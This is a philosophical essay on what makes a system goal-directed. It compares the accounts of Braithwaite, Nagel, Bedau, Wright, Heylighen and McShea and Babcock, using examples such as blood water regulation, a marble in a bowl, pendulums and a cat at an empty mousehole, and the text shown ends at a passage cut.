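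Behavior can be plastic by this definition even if the animal always takes the same route to its goal. Suppose three streets lead to a cat's home, and each may be open or blocked, which makes eight possible sets of conditions. A cat that tries each street in turn gets home in seven of them, all except the one in which every street is blocked. A second cat knows only the high street, so she gets home in the four sets in which it is open. Her variancy has four members, so her behavior is also plastic.

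The usual explanation of plasticity would exclude the second cat. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), for instance, counts a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. The second cat has one starting position and one path. To match this explanation, the formal definition would have to count only conditions that make a difference to the chain.

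Braithwaite thought that a teleological explanation is useful when the circumstances we expect all fall within the variancy. We can then predict the end without predicting the path. How useful the explanation is depends on how we came to know the variancy. If we worked it out from causal laws, we could have made the same prediction from those laws without mentioning a goal. If we learned it by watching earlier cases, the teleological explanation lets us predict something we otherwise couldn't. The owner, who knows nothing about the cat's nervous system, is in this second position, as are most biologists with most animals.

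### Changes that cancel

Nagel set out his own version in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in two lectures in 1977. By then he called it the system-property view. His standard illustration was the water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 percent. (That figure is right for plasma, the liquid part of blood, but whole blood is closer to 80 percent water.) Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the kidneys as removing water from the blood and the muscles as releasing water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together these changes bring the concentration back.

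To state this generally, Nagel described a system $S$ by a list of state variables. Each variable gives the condition of one part that matters to the target $G$. In the blood case we can use three:

- $A$, the water that drinking adds or sweating takes away
- $B$, the rate at which the kidneys remove water
- $C$, the rate at which the muscles release it

Suppose $S$ is in $G$, and $A$ then changes in a way that would take $S$ out of $G$ if $B$ and $C$ stayed the same. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. $S$ is "directively organized" toward $G$ if, whenever a primary variation within a certain range occurs, the other variables change so that $S$ stays in $G$ or returns to it. The wider the range, the more directively organized the system. Nagel allowed a variable for the environment to play the same part as $A$, so the definition has much the same form whether we count the drink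 as inside or outside the system.

Nagel took two signs of goal-directedness from earlier writers, and his wording became standard. A system's behavior is *plastic* with respect to a target if the system can reach the target along alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if the system can, within limits, adjust its behavior to internal or external changes that threaten to keep it from the target. The blood is plastic because it can return to 90 percent water from above or below that level, through different combinations of kidney and muscle activity. It is persistent because, if a person takes a drink halfway through the recovery, the kidneys adjust how much they do and the blood still returns to 90 percent.

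If the state includes everything relevant, these signs are equivalent for a one-time disturbance and differ only when a disturbance keeps acting.

Bedau restates both signs of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, in terms of forces. Behavior is plastic if the restoring forces can come in various strengths and from various directions, and persistent if equal and opposite restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting ones. This formulation suits pendulums and marbles, which easily meet both conditions. Nagel tried to exclude them by also requiring the state variables to be independent of one another, but Bedau thinks this requirement fails.

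In 1977, Nagel defended his view against two rivals. One was the intentional view, which holds that goal-directed behavior comes from an agent's wish to bring something about. Nagel objected that this leaves out machines, parts of organisms, and organisms too simple to have wishes. A defender could say that these have something analogous to a wish, but Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material is usefully like a desire to become a frog.

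The biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view, on which a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which is programmed but doesn't seem to be aimed at anything. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, attributes this to the reflex's lack of persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the body doesn't try another way to kick.

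Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that nobody can see the program. We judge that a salmon is heading for its home stream by watching it swim, so Nagel thought the definition should be about the behavior we observe. Okasha finds this unconvincing, and he seems right, because the evidence we use to recognize goal-directedness need not be what makes something goal-directed. For centuries, for example, doctors diagnosed diabetes by the taste of urine, although the disease is a disorder of insulin.

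### The blood in whole numbers

A toy version of the blood case makes it possible to compare the three definitions exactly. In one period, drinking or sweating changes the water in the blood by $d$ units, with $d$ negative for a loss. The kidneys can remove $k$ units, where $k$ is anything from 0 to 3. The muscles can release $m$ units, where $m$ is anything from 0 to 1. The target is no net change:

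$$d - k + m = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad k - m = d.$$

The value of $k - m$ can be anything from −1 (kidneys idle, muscles at full strength) to 3 (kidneys at full strength, muscles idle), so the organs can cancel any $d$ in that range. If $d$ is above 3, at least $d - 3$ units stay in the blood, and if $d$ is below −1, the blood ends up short by at least $-1 - d$ units.

| Water added (d) | Kidneys remove (k) | Muscles release (m) | Net change |
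|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For most values of $d$, more than one combination of $k$ and $m$ works. When $d = 1$, the kidneys can remove one unit of water while the muscles add none ($k = 1$, $m = 0$), or remove two units while the muscles add one ($k = 2$, $m = 1$). At the ends of the range there is only one solution, so a $d$ of 3 can be cancelled only by $k = 3$ and $m = 0$.

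The organs must actually make the right correction, as well as be able to make it. If the kidneys removed 1 unit every time and the muscles released none, the amount of water would be right only when $d$ was 1. The table therefore assumes a rule: the kidneys remove any surplus, and the muscles make up any shortage, up to their limits. All three definitions are about what the system would do under this rule if $d$ were different.

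Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel each describe the range from −1 to 3 in different terms. For Sommerhoff, it is the range over which the organs' response is directively correlated with the water that arrives. An earlier event, such as the drink itself, sends water to the blood and also sets off the response, and Sommerhoff calls this event the coenetic variable. For Braithwaite, the range is the variancy with respect to "no net change", given that the blood starts at its normal level. For Nagel, it is the range of primary variations that the system can compensate for, which strictly excludes 0 because at 0 there is nothing to compensate for.

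Braithwaite wanted to measure plasticity by the size of the range. In whole units, the range has five members. If $d$ can take any value in the range, there are infinitely many members, so we have to use the range's length, which is 4. Suppose a second animal has kidneys that remove up to 2 units and muscles that release up to 2, so that its range runs from −2 to 2. This range also has five members and a length of 4, so the two animals are equally plastic by either measure, although the first copes better with floods and the second with drought. If we say instead, as Nagel did, that the more inclusive range ranks higher, we can't rank the two animals, because neither range contains the other. Most people would call the second animal better regulated in a desert, but that judgment also depends on how often each disturbance occurs.

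The range also depends on how long we wait. Suppose any surplus or shortage of water carries over into the next period, and the organs respond to the total at that point. After a single drink of 5 units, the kidneys remove 3 in the first period and the other 2 in the second. Given enough periods, this system recovers from a single disturbance of any size. But if 5 units arrive in every period, the surplus grows by 2 each time. The range of −1 to 3 therefore describes both the single disturbances the system can cancel within one period and the steady ones it can cancel forever.

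### How the definitions settle the five choices

The three authors made places in different ways for the five choices that the general form leaves open.

| Choice | Directive correlation | Variancy | Directive organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Between response and environment | Between the system and its field conditions | Around S, with the environment as an optional extra variable |
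| State space | One variable each for the earlier event, the environment and the response | No fixed list: a starting state and the chain that follows | An explicit list of state variables |
| Target set | A later event | A type of event that ends the chain | A state that the system keeps or regains |
| Disturbances | A range of earlier events | All the field conditions that the system can cope with | Changes that would remove the target if nothing else changed |
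| Time | Three dated moments | Until the goal first occurs | A chosen period |

The entries for the target set matter most in practice. Braithwaite's chains stop when the goal occurs, which suits a cat going home. They suit the blood less well, because the blood is at its target most of the time and the regulation never finishes. Treating each drink as the start of a new chain would split one steady activity into a long series of short ones. Nagel's definition fits regulation closely but suits hunting less well. A falcon spends most of a hunt in flight before it catches any prey, so it has to count as directively organized because it keeps returning to a course that leads to the prey.

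Braithwaite improved on how the general form handles disturbances. Under the general form, the observer has to name a class of disturbances and then check whether the system still reaches its target despite them, which gives a yes or a no. To find Braithwaite's variancy, the observer names only the target and then works out the set of conditions under which the system can reach it. Nagel's range of primary variations can be found in the same way.

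The observer still makes the other choices. If we accept a net change of up to half a unit, the range in the toy example widens to −1.5 to 3.5. If we move the muscles outside the system and count their water as another disturbance, the range for the kidneys alone is 0 to 3.

### What the range adds to feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described how a system behaves on a particular run, in which a signal from the goal changes its course. The later definitions depend on runs that never take place. Suppose an animal drank 2 units of water yesterday and its kidneys removed 2. To call the blood system goal-directed, we also have to say what would have happened if the animal had drunk 3, or sweated out 1. Nagel wrote that if more or less water had entered the blood than actually did, the kidneys or the muscles would have adjusted their activity accordingly.

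The range of circumstances is therefore counterfactual, in that it concerns what would happen under conditions that may never arise. This raises difficulties when a goal is never reached, but we can still test it by giving the animal 3 units tomorrow.

Okasha discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. In nature, brightness changes along with many other things, including how easily predators can see, so ordinary observation can't show which of these is the target. By shining artificial lights on the plankton, an experimenter can show that they move to keep the brightness around them steady, even though Okasha thinks the behavior probably evolved because it helped them avoid predators.

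The range also limits what an observer can interpret as the goal, and the 1943 paper was weakest on this point. Suppose someone claims that the toy system's goal is to gain exactly 1 unit of water. Among whole numbers, only $d = 4$ produces that result, while five values produce no net change. Once the system's responses are fixed, an observer can't choose just any target and expect it to have a wide range.

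This comparison works only between targets of similar size. If the target is "a net change of anywhere between −100 and 100", the range runs from −101 to 103, and if the target includes every outcome, the range has no limits, so a wide range is impressive only when the target is small. Nagel required $G$ to be a distinctive state of the system, perhaps to exclude targets like these, but he didn't say how narrow it had to be.

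None of the three definitions mentions feedback. The goalkeeper may commit to her move at the moment of the kick, Braithwaite's causal chains can run through any mechanism, and Nagel required only that the changes cancel out. In real cases, they often do so because of feedback. Okasha calls persistence closely related to negative feedback, and it is hard to see how an animal could handle surprises partway through without something like it. Mayr, however, thought that feedback makes a process more precise but isn't what makes it goal-directed.

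Defining goal-directedness by success, without reference to mechanism, makes it hard to account for attempts that always fail. If the 1943 paper's patient with a damaged cerebellum spills the water every time, his variancy for drinking is empty, even though he was trying to drink.

### What "reduction" meant

The three authors were reductionists about goals. They thought that we can restate any true teleological statement as a causal one and lose nothing that matters to science. Take "The kidneys removed 3 units in order to keep the water in the blood steady." The restatement has four parts:

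1. Three units of water reached the blood.
2. Their arrival caused the kidneys to remove 3 units.
3. If any other amount from −1 to 3 had arrived, it would have caused the kidneys or the muscles to change the water by the same amount in the other direction.
4. In each of these cases, the net change would have been zero.

The definition no longer uses the words "goal", "purpose" and "in order to", and no cause comes after its effect. The third part matters most, because without it we would only know that 3 units came in and 3 went out.

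E. S. Russell's five rules describe the same pattern, but in words like "goal" and "end". Tugby notes that such words are dispensable on the system-property view. According to Nagel, when we say that the kidneys have the function of removing water, we presuppose that the body is directed at some goal and claim that removing water contributes to it. So if we can restate the goal in causal terms, we can restate the function too.

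The restatement leaves out where the system came from. Tugby calls goal-directedness, on this view, a "here-and-now" property. A regulator that came together by accident could have it. A designer can't give a system this property just by wishing, and can be mistaken about the system's goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener had pointed out in 1950 that someone might build a weapon that turned out to be organized to kill the wrong people. The reductionists also left designers out on principle, because an intention is itself directed at a goal, so explaining a torpedo's goal by an engineer's intention would only explain one goal by another.

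Reducing goals in this sense doesn't deny that they exist. On Nagel's account, it is true that the body regulates its water. Suppes reports that Nagel saw no real possibility of fully reducing biology to physics and chemistry. Biologists explain things by their goals far more often than physicists do, but Nagel held that the form of these explanations isn't radically different. He thought the choice between mentioning a goal and mentioning a mechanism was largely one of emphasis, either on where a process leads or on the conditions it starts from.

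A philosopher can accept that some systems would reach the same end under many conditions, which Braithwaite called plasticity, and still deny that goal-directedness reduces to this pattern. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) builds on plasticity to look for a definition of goal-directedness robust enough that most physicalists would deny that anything in nature has it. The two sides disagree about what makes a system plastic. For Nagel, the arrangement of its parts and the ordinary laws of nature are enough.

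The restatement also provides no way to decide which systems it should apply to. Okasha observes that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they knew which processes are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against that list. Nagel did have some doubts about the list. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, he recalled that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed because each was moving toward its natural place. Physicists later explained the motion without a goal. Nagel thought it was at least an open question whether the current distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an identifiable objective basis.

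## Does a marble in a bowl have a goal?

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rocks back and forth, and comes to rest at the bottom. It does this from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it on the way, it still ends up at the bottom. Its behavior therefore shows both of Nagel's signs, plasticity and persistence. So does the behavior of a damped pendulum, one that friction gradually brings to rest, when a gust of wind disturbs it. Yet almost nobody thinks the marble or the pendulum is trying to get anywhere.

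This is the equilibrium problem. Bedau thinks that suitable changes to the system-property view can answer most other objections, but that this one recurs. Nagel admitted that his two signs apply to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

The example works only with friction. Bedau also counts the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium state, but a push can make such a pendulum swing wider forever, so it doesn't return to its old swing, just as the rule with $a = 1$ never returned to its old value.

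### A marble and a controller with the same equation

Let $x$ be the marble's distance from the bottom, measured along a line through the center. For small distances, the marble obeys

$$\ddot{x} = -\kappa x - \beta \dot{x},$$

where $\dot{x}$ is its velocity and $\ddot{x}$ its acceleration. Gravity and the curve of the bowl fix $\kappa$, and friction fixes $\beta$.

A puck on a flat, slippery table can be made to move like the marble. A camera tracks the puck, a computer calculates $-\kappa x - \beta \dot{x}$ from its displacement from a cross marked on the table, and small fans give it exactly that acceleration. The puck and the marble then follow the same path from the same start and respond alike to the same push. Under a steady sideways acceleration $c$, both settle at a distance $c/\kappa$ from the target, which is the lasting error of a controller without integral action.

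Many people would say that the puck's controller has a goal and the marble doesn't. If they are right, no definition based only on how $x$ changes can be correct, because $x$ changes in the same way in both cases. The difference would have to lie in the mechanism, the system's history, or what its behavior is good for. If there is no such difference, either both have a goal or neither does.

### Two quick replies

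One reply is to accept that the marble has a goal, along with every other system that returns to an equilibrium. Bedau gives two reasons against this. The first is Nagel's worry that if nearly everything is goal-directed, the concept no longer distinguishes anything. The second is that the definition can assign the wrong goal to a broken system. Suppose a thermostat has a faulty sensor and holds a room at 26 degrees when the dial is set to 20. The thermostat is persistent and plastic with respect to 26, so the definition makes 26 its goal, though most people would say that it is failing to reach 20. This second reason is an objection to the system-property view in general, since it applies to thermostats whether or not marbles have goals.

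Another reply is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it returns to. Bedau objects that there would then be no goal-directed systems without humans, and that organisms nobody has discovered would have no goals. He adds that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble and bowl a goal.

### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

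Nagel thought that pendulums and marbles were too simple to be goal-directed. He therefore required the variables in a goal-directed system to be "orthogonal", or independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. It isn't clear which variables he meant. Bedau considers several readings and some further conditions that a defender might try, which he labels S1 to S6.

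He tests them against the blood system and some modified pendulums. The rubber pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band, which changes length with temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs beneath a balloon, so the pull of gravity on its bob varies with altitude. The magnetic pendulum has a steel bob that swings above a magnet.

| Condition | Simple pendulum | Rubber pendulum | Magnetic pendulum | Blood system |
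|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: at least two independent variables govern the system | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| S2: at least two independent restoring forces govern it | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| S3: the restoring forces are independent but also coordinated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| S4: the restoring variables are independent of the deflecting ones | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
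| S5: as S4, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| S6: the causal link from deflecting to restoring variables is not simple and direct | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets |

The balloon pendulum gives the same results as the rubber one. A successful condition would exclude all the pendulums and keep the blood system. Only S6 does this, at least on a natural reading, and Bedau has to construct a special case against it.

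S1 excludes an ideal pendulum, because its displacement fixes the force that restores it. But the rubber pendulum meets S1, because temperature and gravity affect it independently. Most real pendulums also meet S1, because air resistance varies and bobs wear away. Anyone who denies that a simple pendulum has a goal must therefore reject S1, since the extra variable has nothing to do with the pendulum's return and can't be what the ideal pendulum lacked.

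**S2** deals with this by counting only forces that help to restore the target. In the blood system, the kidneys and the muscles both do so, whereas gravity alone restores the rubber pendulum. The magnetic pendulum is a counterexample to S2, because gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back. This counterexample rests partly on intuition, since someone could insist that the magnet gives the pendulum a very modest goal. S2 also excludes a torpedo that steers with a single rudder, because it has only one restoring force, yet the torpedo is a favorite example among proponents of the system-property view.

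**S3** requires the restoring forces to work together, which gravity and magnetism do not. Bedau replies that the kidneys and muscles don't work together either, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. So Nagel's example, as he described it, fails S3. It is less clear that a real mammal fails, because its brain monitors the concentration of the blood and controls both thirst and the hormone that makes the kidneys hold back water. The torpedo with one rudder still fails S3. Bedau also believes that some equilibrium systems without goals meet S3, but he leaves that argument to another paper.

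**S4** fails for a logical reason that doesn't depend on intuitions about pendulums. It requires the restoring variables to be independent of the deflecting ones, but a persistent system is one whose restoring forces adjust to the deflecting forces. If the kidneys' activity were independent of how much an animal drank, they couldn't regulate its blood. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield rightly criticized Nagel's position along these lines in 1976.

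**S5** was Nagel's answer to Woodfield. He allowed the two sets of variables to depend on each other as long as the system itself creates the dependence. For example, a linkage, rather than a law of nature, connects an engine's speed to the spread of its Watt governor's arms. If someone disconnects the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread. Bedau's counterexample is a bowl that someone shatters or whose sides someone slices off. The marble no longer returns, so its return also depended on how the system was put together.

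Bedau's argument still defeats S5 if we bend the bowl instead of shattering it, which avoids the objection that a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to be independent of anything. At a displacement of one centimeter, the restoring force is strong in a steep bowl, weak in a shallow bowl, and zero on a flat plate. The law of gravity doesn't fix the force until we specify the bowl's shape, just as the laws of mechanics don't fix the spread of the arms until we specify the linkage. Nagel's version is also circular as a definition of goal-directedness, because it explains the permitted balance by the variables' role in "goal-directed processes".

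**S6** comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. On this proposal, a marble has no goal because its displacement produces the restoring force too directly. In reply, Bedau imagines a steel bob hanging on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and couples this pendulum to a second one. The apparatus sits in a gravity-free chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet. He thinks the causal connections are now complex and indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

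This is the weakest of his six counterarguments. The traffic and the waterfall affect how strongly the bob is pulled back, but they don't respond to where the bob is. When the bob moves a centimeter, the magnet still acts on it directly, so the contraption arguably fails S6 just as a simple pendulum does. Making the link indirect would require a sensor to measure the bob's position and a computer to adjust the magnet accordingly. That machine is much like the puck's controller, and many people would say it has a goal. S6 is still flawed, because "simple and direct" is vague and may exclude the Watt governor, whose link is a few rods and a valve.

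All these refutations except those of S3 and S4 assume that an ordinary pendulum has no goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, doubts that we can draw firm conclusions from such examples, because they rely on intuitions about what a concept covers. Bedau has shown that we can't exclude pendulums and keep the blood system by counting variables, but he hasn't shown that we must exclude pendulums.

His list also omits negative feedback, an obvious candidate. The puck's controller has a part that registers the gap, and the marble doesn't. Tugby notes that requiring a feedback mechanism excludes pendulums and marbles, and he regards this as compatible with Nagel's condition. Bedau says in a note that definitions based on internal structure face analogous problems, but he doesn't give the argument there. It is hard to say what makes something a sensor without mentioning its purpose. The spread of a governor's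 arms varies with the engine's speed, but the marble's height up the side of the bowl also varies with its distance from the bottom.

### Behavior that is good for something

According to Bedau, some equilibrium systems lack goals because their behavior has no value for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble's rolling to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone.

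To test this, he keeps the marble and bowl as they are and adds a benefit. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. (Shrimps have a similar organ, a small sac where a grain rests on sensory hairs.) He also imagines people who put a bowl and marble on a surface to measure how stable it is. In both cases the marble moves as before, but now its movement has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

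Something can be good for $Y$ in Bedau's sense only if $Y$ has interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant better off. A vortex in a draining bathtub also needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

One could object that the creature and the people bring in much more than a benefit, because they are already complex, goal-directed systems and the marble contributes to what they do. Bedau replies that complexity alone doesn't explain the change, since a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system and still have no goals. But defenders of the system-property view don't claim that every complex system has goals. Unlike the solar system, the creature corrects its posture when it tips, which is the sort of behavior they call goal-directed. So the test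 doesn't separate value from regulation.

The more serious objection is that value doesn't fully solve the equilibrium problem. Rain runs down a hillside into a valley from many starting points and may water a farm there, but it isn't aiming at the farm. Bedau accepts that value is necessary but not sufficient, and that it must play a suitable role. He also concedes that the behavior need not be good for anything, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. A useless machine can then have a goal, but only if we explain one goal by another, which the reductionists wanted to avoid. The concession also leaves open why someone who merely cares about the marble isn't an "appropriate person".

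Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* grounds standards of success and failure in the way an organism maintains itself, without starting from value. It treats goals as temporary attractors within that larger activity. A marble does nothing to maintain itself, so it has no such standards. A torpedo has none either, and its goals would have to come from the people who use it.

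### Behavior that occurs because of its result

The rain reaches the farm, but it doesn't flow downhill because that waters the farm. Larry Wright, the philosopher who used plankton as a test case, turned this thought into a definition. On his account, a system does $B$ for the sake of $G$ if two conditions hold:

1. $B$ tends to bring about $G$.
2. $B$ occurs because it tends to bring about $G$.

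Rolling inward tends to bring the marble to the bottom, so the marble meets condition 1. Whether it meets condition 2 depends on what "because" means.

If "because" means that the system's behavior varies with what would bring about the goal, this reading doesn't separate a torpedo from a marble. When a ship moves to the left, a torpedo must turn left to hit it, and it does. When someone tilts a bowl, its lowest point moves, and the marble rolls toward the new lowest point. The marble can't get there if a low ridge surrounds the bottom, because it would have to roll uphill, and a torpedo can't get round a sandbank either. A cat would climb over the ridge, which fits E. S. Russell's rule that if one method fails, others may follow.

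Alternatively, condition 2 may refer to history. A cat stalks mice because stalking has fed cats in the past, and engineers gave the torpedo its steering because such steering helps torpedoes hit ships. Nothing comparable explains why the marble rolls. This reading excludes the marble, but it gives up the system-property view, since a regulator that formed by accident would not have a goal. The reading can also change what the goal is. If Okasha is right about why the plankton's behavior evolved, their goal is to avoid predators, and keeping brightness steady is only a means to that.

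Critics of accounts like Wright's usually look for a counterexample in a process that keeps itself going. Suppose a log lodges across a stream and slows the water behind it. The slower water drops its silt, which holds the log in place. Slowing the water therefore tends to keep the log where it is, and the log continues to slow the water because of that effect. The log meets both of Wright's conditions, yet it isn't slowing the water in order to stay put. A defender can add that natural selection, learning or a designer must have favored the behavior over alternatives. This excludes the log, but it only lists the acceptable kinds of history without explaining what they have in common.

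### Attractors that need a flow of energy

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, still interprets a goal as an attractor, but only one far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the condition in which there is no net flow of energy or matter through a system. A marble can stay at the bottom of a bowl forever without any supply of energy, whereas a hovering hummingbird falls if it stops burning sugar. An animal also has to keep using energy to hold the water in its blood at its normal level, so Heylighen's restriction gives the expected answer for Bedau's main examples. It also distinguishes the puck from the marble, because the puck's fans need power.

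Heylighen argues that plasticity, persistence and the other traditional signs of goal-directedness follow once we treat goals as attractors of this kind. He also suggests that resilient attractors can arise without a designer in networks of chemical reactions, and that the resulting self-maintaining "organizations" are an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems.

Many critics think his restriction still includes too much. Bedau's bathtub vortex and a candle flame both need a constant flow, and both recover from small disturbances. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, set a stricter condition. They start from self-organizing processes that tend to bring themselves to an end, as a flame does by using up its wax. They require such processes to be linked so that each supplies conditions that limit and support the other, and together they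 suppress the tendency to run down. This condition excludes a lone flame, but it also excludes a thermostat.

The restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues raise the case of Lenia in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026). Lenia is an artificial world on a computer, made of a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, which it updates according to the values around it. Some patterns hold their shape as they travel across the grid and regain it after certain disturbances. These patterns meet many of the traditional criteria for goal-directedness, but they can't count as far from equilibrium because Lenia has no energy variable.

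The energy used by the computer running Lenia shouldn't count, because a computer simulating a marble in a bowl uses energy too, and that shouldn't give the simulated marble a goal. It is better to look for something in Lenia that plays the role of energy. Lenia's rule makes cells grow or decay at every step, and a pattern persists only while growth and decay balance, so perhaps the blank grid corresponds to equilibrium. Cool and colleagues compare Lenia to physical systems, but they stress that the analogy is only qualitative. Unless someone makes it exact, we can't use Heylighen's restriction to determine which simulated systems have goals.

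According to Cool and colleagues, Heylighen introduced the restriction because a ball in a bowl doesn't show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". If that is his main reason, his account depends on the same intuition as Bedau's counterexamples.

### Direction from a surrounding field

Daniel McShea, a biologist, and Gunnar Babcock, a philosopher, think that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger physical structure, or field, that surrounds it. A ship's noise fills the water around it, so a homing torpedo can pick up the sound wherever it strays, which explains its persistence. The torpedo can also start from anywhere within the sound, which explains its plasticity. By contrast, a thrown ball that a gust blows off course doesn't return to its path. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, also point out that an old mechanical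 watch doesn't correct itself when it runs slow, whereas a watch that takes the time from a phone's signal does.

They accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only slightly. The degree depends partly on how many levels of fields and guided parts are nested inside one another. The ball is a uniform object in one field. A bacterium following a trail of food has some internal structure, and a dung beetle has a great deal, including many systems that run in parallel.

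The dung beetle is Babcock and McShea's best example, but it also shows what is wrong with their account. It rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put small shields on beetles' heads. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight line, and those that couldn't became disoriented. The beetles need the sky for guidance, but a beetle heading east and a beetle heading west see the same Milky Way, so the sky can't determine where either is going. The beetle uses the sky as a fixed reference, while its heading comes from something inside it. This conflicts with Babcock and McShea's claim that only the field directs.

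McShea and Babcock say that a gravitational field guides the marble, but a thrown ball is in the same field and, on their own account, isn't directed at anything. The sloping side of the bowl turns the downward pull into a push toward the center. They allow solid fields, such as the banks that guide rain into a lake, so they could say that the field is the bowl, or the bowl and gravity together. Either way, it becomes hard to find anything that couldn't be a field. McShea and Babcock even count a mosquito population as a field when caribou move away from dense mosquitoes, because the population is large, physical and all around the herd.

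Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism. Even if so, nobody uses the concept of a mechanism by itself to decide which things have goals. The John Templeton Foundation's summary of their research project, *purpose agency and field theory*, lists what counts as a directing field among the questions that need more work.

### A very small amount of goal-directedness

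One can accept the marble as a minimal case of goal-directedness without believing in directing fields. Tugby points out that Braithwaite and Nagel held that systems can be more or less plastic and persistent, so they could have said that the marble has a goal to a lesser degree than a homing missile. The marble returns to the bottom only from places within the bowl. Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since in 1950 they were willing to call a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel goal-directed.

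This also answers Nagel's worry that the concept would become superfluous. Every physical object has a temperature, but the concept is still useful because some objects are hotter than others.

But calling the marble only slightly goal-directed requires a scale that ranks it near the bottom, and the range of disturbances a system can recover from doesn't provide one. A compass needle swings back to north from almost any angle, whereas a home heating system fails on a cold enough night, so the compass ranks higher if we measure how much of a system's state space lies in the basin. If we instead count levels of nesting, as McShea and Babcock do, Bedau's contraption might outrank a bacterium. Cool and colleagues suggest using the complexity of a system's whole set of attractors and basins, which would put the ball in a bowl, Lenia's patterns and living things on one continuum, but they present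 this as a possibility and haven't constructed the measure.

Bedau would reject any such scale because he thinks having a goal differs in kind from merely behaving as if one had it. His pendulums show that adding parts isn't enough, but they don't show that every scale must fail. He never varied the most obvious difference between a cat and a marble, which is that the cat tries another way when the direct one is blocked, while the marble stays where it is. A scale could measure how many kinds of obstacle a system can get around, as well as how far one can push it and still have it return. The marble would score close to zero on that scale, but so would the puck with its camera and computer, since its controller only pushes it straight at the cross. Anyone sure that the puck has a goal and the marble doesn't would then have to give up that view or base it on something other than the two systems'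 behavior.

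## Can a system be directed at something it never reaches?

The system-property view seemed to count too many things as goal-directed in the marble case, but it seems to count too few when a system fails to reach its goal. Suppose a cat crouches all afternoon at a mousehole where no mouse lives. Almost anyone would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, even though there is none to catch.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this cat to raise two difficulties in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958), and he returned to them in a 1963 book. The first, the missing goal-object, is that the cat's goal involves a mouse when there is no mouse. The second, multiple goals, is that the same crouching would fit a cat after a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream, and we can't tell from the outcome which it is after.

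### What an empty mousehole breaks

For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a goal was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with "another object or event". A cat waiting at a mouse hole with no mouse in it has no such object to be correlated with. Their account of feedback fails too, because it requires signals from the goal, and there are none from an absent mouse. Treating the hole as the source of the signals, because it may still smell of mice, doesn't save the account. The hole would then be the goal-object, and the cat should have stopped waiting when it got there hours ago.

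The failures that the 1943 paper describes are less damaging to it. The overshooting machine misses the lamp and the patient spills the water, but the lamp and the mouth exist and guide the movement throughout. Multiple goals affect a different clause, "may be interpreted", which allows one observer to take the crouching as directed at a mouse and another as directed at cream.

Braithwaite's definition requires the chain of events to end in an event of the goal type Γ, so it excludes a cat that crouches waiting for a mouse that isn't there and then walks away. According to Tugby, Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop this requirement and consider only the variancy, the set of conditions under which the cat *would* attain Γ. Suppose the cat would catch a mouse whether it came out slowly or quickly. The variancy for catching a mouse then has two members, so the crouching is plastic with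 respect to that end. But the cat would also reach a bowl of cream whether the owner put it on the left or the right, so the variancy for cream has two members as well. The revised definition therefore also counts the crouching as directed at cream, and at every other end the cat would pursue if it got the chance.

The variancy separates two kinds of failure. The cat's variancy for catching a mouse includes some circumstances, though not those of the actual afternoon, while the patient's variancy for drinking is empty.

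### The counterfactual reply

Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that a defender of the system-property view should stop relying on what actually happens. The revised definition is roughly this:

*A system is directed at G if it would reach G in suitable conditions.*

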